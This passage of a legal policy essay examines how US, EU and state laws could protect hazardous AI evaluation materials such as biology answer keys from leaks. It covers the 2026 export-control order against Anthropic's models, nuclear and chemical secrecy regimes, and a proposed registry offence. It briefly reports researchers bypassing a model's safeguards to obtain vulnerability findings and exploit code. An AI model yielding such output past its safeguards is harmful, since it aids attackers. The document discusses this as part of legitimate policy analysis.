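In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls in response to an AI evaluation finding, though it restricted the models rather than the finding. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

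On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those in the United States, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

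Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter mentioned China and Russia.

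The department often sends private letters of this kind, mostly about semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown had two main doubts about it. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it.

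Four members of Congress wrote to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, and whether other companies' models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Meanwhile, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

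The restrictions ended before any court tested them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), on 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic made several security commitments, and access resumed the next day.

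The department could send a similar letter to an evaluator, ordering it not to share a particular answer key with foreigners without a licence. The letter could take effect at once and would make it much easier to prove that a later violation was wilful. It would be a stronger use of the law than the June order, because written instructions fit the definition of technology better than access to a model does. But it would stop the evaluator from sharing the key with British government testers or its own foreign staff until it got a licence. The exemption for published material might also still protect someone who posted the key.

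The June case also shows how hard it is to judge a finding's danger quickly. Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique and found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. It has since proposed scoring such findings by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to discover. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the finding was minor, but the government would need some scale like this to decide which findings deserve legal protection.

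### What the new AI laws protect

The provisions on confidential safety information in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly govern what developers and regulators do with that information. None of the three laws makes it a crime to leak an evaluator's questions.

Article 78 of the EU act requires regulators, and anyone else involved in applying the act, to keep the information they obtain confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, which they must delete when no longer needed. The confidentiality rule would bind an outside expert whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model, but probably not a contractor whom a private evaluator hired for its own research. Article 78 sets no penalty of its own for an individual leaker. Developers of general-purpose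 models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for breaking their own duties under the act.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This rule is better for hazardous findings than the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report because it explicitly allows redaction for public safety but not to avoid embarrassment. New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027 after amendments that brought it close to California's, has a similar redaction rule.

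California also exempts reports of serious safety incidents and certain confidential risk assessments from its public records law. Those exemptions cover what a developer sends to the state, but not an evaluation's answer key held by a state university. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts classified records and confidential commercial information, but an unclassified set of biology questions that a federal agency wrote itself may fit neither exemption.

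California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but only from a large developer. The contractor who posted the biology set would owe no penalty under any of the three laws.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Does it cover the contractor's post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, main offence | Anyone with access | Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will be so used | Life in prison; ten years without intent | No, unless the set is nuclear |
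| Atomic Energy Act, lesser offence | Current and former federal staff, contractors and licensees | Restricted Data | Knowing disclosure | $12,500 fine | No, unless the set is nuclear and the contractor has a federal link |
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Anyone holding the material | National defence information | Wilful disclosure; gross negligence if entrusted with it | Ten years | Unlikely, unless the government guards the set |
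| Export controls | Anyone | Controlled technology | Wilful, for prison | 20 years and $1 million | Doubtful, because the post makes it public |
| Trade secret offence, section 1832 | Anyone | Valuable secrets | Intent to benefit someone economically, and intent or knowledge that it will injure the owner | Ten years | Unlikely, but the owner can sue |
| Section 641 | Anyone | Government property | Knowing theft or transfer | Ten years | No, the set is private |
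| Section 1905 | Mainly federal employees | Confidential business information | None stated; probably knowledge | One year and loss of job | No |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone | Files that are off limits | Intentional access | Usually one or five years | No, the contractor had access |
| Section 842(p) | Anyone | Weapon-making information | Intent that someone use it for violence, or knowledge that the recipient will | 20 years | Only if the contractor wants an attack |
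| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Regulators and others applying the act | Information they obtain under it | None stated | None in the article | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | AI developers | Safety reports and redactions | Varies | Civil penalties | No |

### People who download the file

Several of these laws also apply to people who receive a leaked file. The main offence in the Atomic Energy Act covers anyone who passes on Restricted Data, however they got them, and a separate offence covers anyone who acquires them intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 641 punishes people who knowingly receive stolen government property and intend to keep or use it. The export control statute forbids people to store, use or transfer a controlled item that they know has been exported illegally.

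Almost none of this would help with the biology set. A stranger who copied it to a second website would not have broken a contract, and probably would not have committed a federal crime unless they had a violent purpose. The evaluator could sue a recipient who knew that the file came from a breach of confidence, but trade secret protection weakens as more people read the file.

Copyright might be the quickest remedy. Experts' questions and written answers are original text, unlike the facts in UK Biobank's health records, so the evaluator could send takedown notices to websites that host them. However, someone could immediately repost the material in paraphrased form.

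## What would a new statute need, and what are the objections to it?

Congress could make the contractor's post a crime by protecting test materials because of the harm they could do, regardless of who owns them. Title 13 is only a partial model, because it protects what people tell the government and punishes only those with a role in the census. Two laws on sensitive but unclassified information, one for nuclear sites and one for chemical plants, supply much of what Title 13 lacks. The main AI safety bill before Congress does not include such an offence.

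### How nuclear and chemical sites keep their weaknesses secret

A nuclear power company must have a written plan for guarding its fuel. The plan is private property and usually isn't classified, but it would help a thief or saboteur. In 1980 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to protect such details, known as Safeguards Information. Section 2167 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the Commission to prohibit unauthorised disclosure that could endanger the public by "significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage".

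The rules apply to "any person", not just plant operators, without requiring an oath. Anyone who breaks them can face a civil penalty. A wilful breach is also a crime under the Atomic Energy Act's general penalty clause, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the leaker meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The chemical regime covered plants that terrorists might attack. Their owners gave vulnerability assessments and security plans to CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. Only people with authorised status and a need to know were allowed to see these records, but the rules also covered anyone who gained access to material that they knew, or reasonably should have known, was protected. CISA's *Reporting Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Incidents* required everyone covered to report unauthorised releases to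 the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) required the documents to carry a printed warning that a release "may result in civil penalties or other action".

| | Title 13 | Safeguards Information | Chemical vulnerability information |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Answers that people and businesses give the Census Bureau | Security details of nuclear sites and materials | Security assessments and plans of chemical plants |
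| Who decides what is covered | Congress, in the statute | The Commission, using a test of likely harm | The department, in a list of record types |
| Oath | Required, except for local liaisons | Not required | Not required, but users needed authorisation |
| Later recipients | Not covered | Covered | Covered if they knew or should have known |
| Penalty for a leak | Up to five years in prison | Civil penalty; usually up to two years in prison if wilful | Civil penalty |
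| Still enforced? | Yes | Yes | No, the programme's authority lapsed in 2023 |

Both security regimes protect privately written documents, which is the feature an AI statute would need most. But the government already regulated the sites those regimes cover and knew which documents they had to write. It has no similar list of AI evaluators, so a new statute would need a way to find out which evaluation materials exist.

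### Who decides what is hazardous?

The simplest way is to let owners register their materials voluntarily. An evaluator could ask a federal agency to register its answer key, and leaking the key would then be a crime. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a precedent. It protects information that companies voluntarily submit to the Department of Homeland Security, and federal employees who knowingly disclose that information can go to prison for up to a year. Voluntary registration would miss careless owners, though a funder or developer could make registration a condition of its support.

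The agency should still have to decide whether each item qualifies. An item would qualify if its release could be expected to significantly increase the chance of mass harm, a test easily adapted from the one for Safeguards Information.

A second condition could come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill to regulate the largest AI developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information the public can already get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Nuclear law can be stricter. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021) lets the Energy Department restrict some weapon design information even after declassifying it. The bill's approach is better for AI tests, because punishing someone for repeating public information would do little for safety. The difficult case is a question set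 that combines scattered public facts into something usable. An agency should be able to register such a set, but only if it can explain what combining the facts adds.

The agency should register each item separately. BioTIER includes harmless prompts, which would fail the test, and prompts about legitimate research with some potential for misuse, which would need individual decisions. Registering the whole file would make it a crime to share the harmless prompts.

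The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive unredacted copies of what developers publish and could review disputed redactions in some reports. That official would be well placed to run a register. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and officials at the department's existing testing centre have already been asked to report informally to the White House. A commission with several members, like the one for nuclear power, could at least act only if more than one member agreed.

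### The oath and the offence

Under Title 13, outsiders take an oath because they are helping the Census Bureau. A new statute should require one from everyone who opens a registered item, including an evaluator's contractors and any developer's engineers who can read the prompts. They could swear before a notary, as users of licensed education data do. The nuclear rules show that an oath isn't legally necessary, but it would still be useful as a warning and as evidence.

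The statute could make it an offence for a sworn person to knowingly give a registered item to anyone not authorised to have it, including by posting it online. The prosecutor would have to prove that the leaker knew the item was on the register, much as CIPSEA requires knowledge that the law forbids the disclosure. But the prosecutor would not have to prove that the leaker wanted an attack or a profit. The laws on weapon-making information and trade secrets require proof of such motives, so they would probably not cover a contractor who posts a file to inform the public.

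Accidents should stay outside the criminal law, and so should some deliberate misuse. For example, a developer that trains a model on the answers spoils the test, but doesn't necessarily give the answers to people who would use them to cause harm. Contracts and trade secret law can deal with that kind of misuse.

The statute should also list what people may still disclose: that a test exists, who ran it, what the model scored and how serious the evaluator thinks the problem is. For example, SecureBio could still report that a single theme accounted for many of the most careful models' failures on BioTIER, and only the theme's name would go on the register.

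A maximum sentence of five years would match Title 13. A higher maximum for selling an item or passing it to a foreign government would follow the nuclear law, where the maximum rises from two years to 20. The exact figures probably matter less than tracing leaks, so the statute should also fund inspections and marked copies.

### People who receive a copy

The chemical rules applied to people who should have known they were holding protected material. That standard suits a civil penalty but is too low for a prison sentence, because a student who finds an unmarked file on a website may not recognise what it is.

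Under a better rule, once the agency told a recipient that an item was on the register, the recipient would have to stop sharing it and delete it or face a civil penalty. Prison would be reserved for recipients who passed on the item knowing that it was registered and intending to help someone cause mass harm. Hosting companies could have a similar duty to take the item down. Notices would not stop every copy, but because they would not depend on copyright, hosts would have to remove paraphrased versions as well as the original.

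### Courts, records requests and lawsuits

The nuclear statute invokes the part of the Freedom of Information Act that recognises other laws' secrecy rules, so agencies can withhold Safeguards Information. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt the assessment reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under its section on independent verification, but not the unredacted publications that developers must send under a different section. The department would have to rely on existing exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold those publications. A new statute should exempt all registered items from disclosure and override state records laws too, because a state university may hold the answer key.

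For subpoenas, the chemical rules offer a better model than Title 13, which keeps census answers out of court even when a litigant has a good reason to want them. If the victims of an attack sued an AI developer, its test results could be the best evidence that it knew about the danger, and complete immunity from subpoena would hide them. Under the chemical rules, courts had to treat protected records like classified information. With a similar rule, a judge could let a case continue while limiting who sees the test results.

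Congress could also strengthen the owner's civil remedies by setting damages far above the owner's loss, which a contract can't safely do. It could make injunctions easier to get by following the FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, if someone violates an emergency order or is about to, a court must order compliance without requiring proof of irreparable harm. With the same wording for registered items, the owner wouldn't have to prove irreparable harm, which data owners sometimes fail to do.

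### Expiry and appeal

A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards loses much of its danger once the developer fixes the safeguards, so its registration might lapse after a year unless the agency renews it. An answer key to questions about a pathogen, however, could remain dangerous for decades. The agency should review it periodically, but releasing it automatically would be reckless.

The law may also expire, as the chemical regime shows. Congress authorised the programme for four years in 2014, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection and sharing of information* (2016), and later extended it. The authority lapsed on 28 July 2023, and CISA lost its power to enforce the rules, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network. *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, by the chemical security specialist Coyle, links the secrecy rules' legal authority to the period when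 the programme was in effect. The plants still had weaknesses after the lapse, so an AI statute with an end date should state that items already on the register stay protected after it expires.

Appeals under the nuclear law follow the Freedom of Information Act, under which a judge reviews the agency's decision afresh and can read the records in private. That process suits a member of the public who wants a document, but an evaluator who wants to publish its own finding needs a faster one. The FRONTIER Act sets a 30-day limit for reviewing redactions in assessment reports, but only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can request a review. Evaluators should also be able to request one, and the registration should lapse if the agency misses the deadline.

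### What the bills in Congress contain

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators, who could see unredacted records. Its only crime is wilfully violating an emergency order that restricts a model, punishable by up to ten years in prison. An evaluator's employee who leaked a hazardous transcript would not be committing that crime.

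The bill relies on contracts and security rules instead. When an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the developer can ban note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, to protect public safety as well as trade secrets. But for the licensed evaluators, who examine the risks themselves, the bill allows only rules "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information", with no mention of public safety. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by adding a few words.

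Licensed evaluators would also be immune from most lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, but not from lawsuits over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity is meant to encourage people to take on the work, but it could also protect an evaluator whose careless security allowed the leak of a transcript that helped someone use the model in an attack.

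A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes provisions that would establish the federal testing centre by statute and protect whistleblowers. A register would be more stable at a centre created by statute than at one that a department can rename or close.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, praises its provisions on developers' security but describes no offence for leaking test materials. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves without a licence, so the government would know little about who holds hazardous materials, and a criminal statute would be harder to enforce. The lack of a leaking offence may be weak evidence of what Anthropic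 wants. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

### Would the offence violate freedom of speech?

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on interviews and unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block the article under the Atomic Energy Act. Judge Robert Warren agreed, reasoning that the risk of contributing to nuclear war outweighed the harm of wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish. About six months later, a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The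 government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, and the magazine published the article.

The case shows that a judge may restrain publication when the danger is extreme, but it is weak authority because no higher court reviewed it. It also shows that an injunction can achieve little when other people know the secret.

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is a greater obstacle to punishing recipients. Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two union officials during a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania. A radio host, Frederick Vopper, received the tape and broadcast it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected Vopper, who had played no part in the recording and was broadcasting a matter of public concern. The majority reasoned that the usual way to deter illegal recording is to punish the person who does it.

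By that reasoning, the statute is safest when it punishes insiders. A sworn evaluator has accepted secrecy in return for access, as Frank Snepp did at the CIA. An evaluator who wrote the questions has a better argument against punishment, because the secrets did not come from the government. This is another reason to let owners choose whether to register.

The duties on recipients are more vulnerable. The *Bartnicki* majority expressly left open how its rule would apply to trade secrets, and two justices who joined it wrote separately to stress that they considered it narrow. A laboratory procedure also contributes much less to public debate than a call about a pay dispute. But a court might strike down a rule that let the agency stop a newspaper from publishing just by sending a letter. For journalists and other publishers, the agency should first have to obtain a court order, which should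 cover only the hazardous detail. A newspaper could then report that a model had given dangerous instructions without printing them.

### Would it silence whistleblowers?

AI companies have used secrecy agreements to silence their staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A criminal penalty could frighten staff much more than losing shares.

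Existing laws limit such agreements unevenly. Federal trade secret law lets employees and contractors disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, whatever their contract says, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. But many dangerous test results don't involve a violation. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a hypothetical routine safety test that shows a model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. The developer may not have broken any law by building that model.

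California's SB 53 goes further by barring developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The rule also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out an outside evaluator's contractor. Critics quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objected that legislators had narrowed the group of employees covered.

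The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and a secrecy agreement cannot remove its protection. It also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when a person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. An American statute on hazardous evaluation materials shouldn't copy the rule on public disclosures without a limit, because it might excuse posting the answer key itself.

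The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. It would also bar agreements that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that the bill could exclude evaluators under contract to test models. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and Sayidali and colleagues report that the amendment covers contractors.

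The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. The bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a serious safety incident, but it does not prohibit retaliation.

The objection is sound unless Congress protects whistleblowers in the same statute. The statute should let anyone give registered items to designated officials and congressional committees, and cancel any contract term that forbids this. Section 2167 already prevents the nuclear regulator from using its secrecy rules to withhold information from authorised committees. A route to Congress matters when an evaluator suspects that the executive branch is hiding a result. LawAI proposes a dedicated government hotline or office, which could also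 reassure companies that their secrets would be handled securely. The contractor who wanted to warn the public about the biology set would then have a lawful alternative to posting it. The office should have to reply by a deadline, because someone who reports a concern and hears nothing for months might still feel justified in going public.

### Could developers use it to bury bad results?

A developer might ask the agency to register a finding because it is embarrassing. The 2009 executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify something to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency", and Congress could copy that rule. Congress could also let only the organisation that wrote a test or report register it. A developer that wanted to restrict an outside evaluator's finding would then have to convince the agency, with the evaluator present to argue against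 it.

Sometimes the embarrassing conclusion is itself hazardous, for example when it identifies the subject on which a model is weakest. The statute could allow a short delay while the developer fixes the fault, as security researchers often do with software, after which the evaluator could publish. If people have already downloaded an open model, a fix may be impossible, and the agency would face a harder decision because warning users would also inform attackers.

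### Would officials register too much?

Officials would probably restrict too much if nothing stopped them, because they will be blamed for releasing an item that a terrorist later uses but will rarely hear about it if they restrict a harmless one. Researchers would then lose access to work that could help them build better safeguards.

The nuclear statute has three checks on this. The Commission must apply only "the minimum restrictions needed", courts can review its decisions, and when it issues a new rule it must explain to Congress why a less restrictive one would not be enough. An AI statute could add an annual count of items requested, registered and refused. If the agency refused almost nothing, Congress would have reason to look more closely. These checks work only if someone uses them, and few outsiders can challenge the secrecy of a file they have never seen. The agency should therefore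 pay independent scientists to review a random sample.

### Would evaluators stop doing this work?

A small non-profit might decide that work on dangerous biology isn't worth the risk of a prison sentence. Even an investigation that ended without charges could use up its budget. Independent evaluators are already few, and if some of them left, developers would face less independent scrutiny.

Voluntary registration partly answers this objection. An evaluator that disliked the law could keep relying on contracts, and someone working only on unregistered material would face no new criminal liability. The actual-knowledge requirement would protect staff who made honest mistakes. Congress could also let evaluators ask the agency in advance whether a planned publication was safe, and bar prosecution of anyone who relied on the answer. But registration may not stay voluntary in practice, because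 developers could refuse to work with unregistered evaluators. The small non-profit would then have to accept the criminal risk or give up access.

### What about leakers abroad?

Congress can apply a criminal law to conduct in other countries, but prosecutors still need to arrest the defendant. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries. Britain might therefore be unable to send a leaker to the United States until it had a comparable offence. China and Russia would be very unlikely to help.

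A statute would still reach American evaluators who sell to foreign buyers, and foreign staff who work or travel in the United States. It would also support takedown orders against American hosting companies, wherever the leaker lives. Before sharing an item with anyone the statute wouldn't reach, the owner has to decide whether it would have any remedy against that person. If it wouldn't, the owner can withhold the item or show it only on a supervised computer.

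### What the executive branch could do first

Several measures need no new legislation and could start sooner, but nearly all require the evaluator to have some link to the federal government.

Agencies could put secrecy terms in their grants and testing agreements. President Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous biological research similarly directed agencies to make compliance a material condition of payment, which could create liability under the False Claims Act, and to provide for bans of up to five years on federal life sciences funding. The same terms for hazardous test materials would give universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, but would not affect an evaluator that takes no federal money.

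An agency could also require each person under such an agreement to certify every year that they had not disclosed the materials. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison. A leaker who signed the certificate would therefore probably commit a crime, even though the leak itself was only a breach of contract. Someone who leaked openly or refused to sign would not commit this crime.

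Classification carries heavier penalties. The government could commission the most dangerous test sets and classify them from the start. Evaluators would then need security clearances, which would exclude many foreign experts, and the public would learn very little about the results. That may be acceptable for a few answer keys, but it would be a poor way to run ordinary safety testing.

Agencies can also mark sensitive files as "controlled unclassified information", a label that President Obama standardised in 2010. The label sets handling rules for federal staff and contractors but creates no crime. An export control letter could apply to a private evaluator with no federal contract, but only for transfers to foreigners, and it might fail once somebody posts the file. The emergency powers law behind the rule on bulk genomic data requires a foreign threat and exempts informational materials,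 an exemption that a leaker would cite.

None of these routes would clearly make it a crime for the contractor to post a privately owned biology set publicly for free. They also lack most of the safeguards Congress could write into a statute, such as a right of appeal and a protected channel for whistleblowers. A later president could withdraw many of these routes without a vote in Congress.
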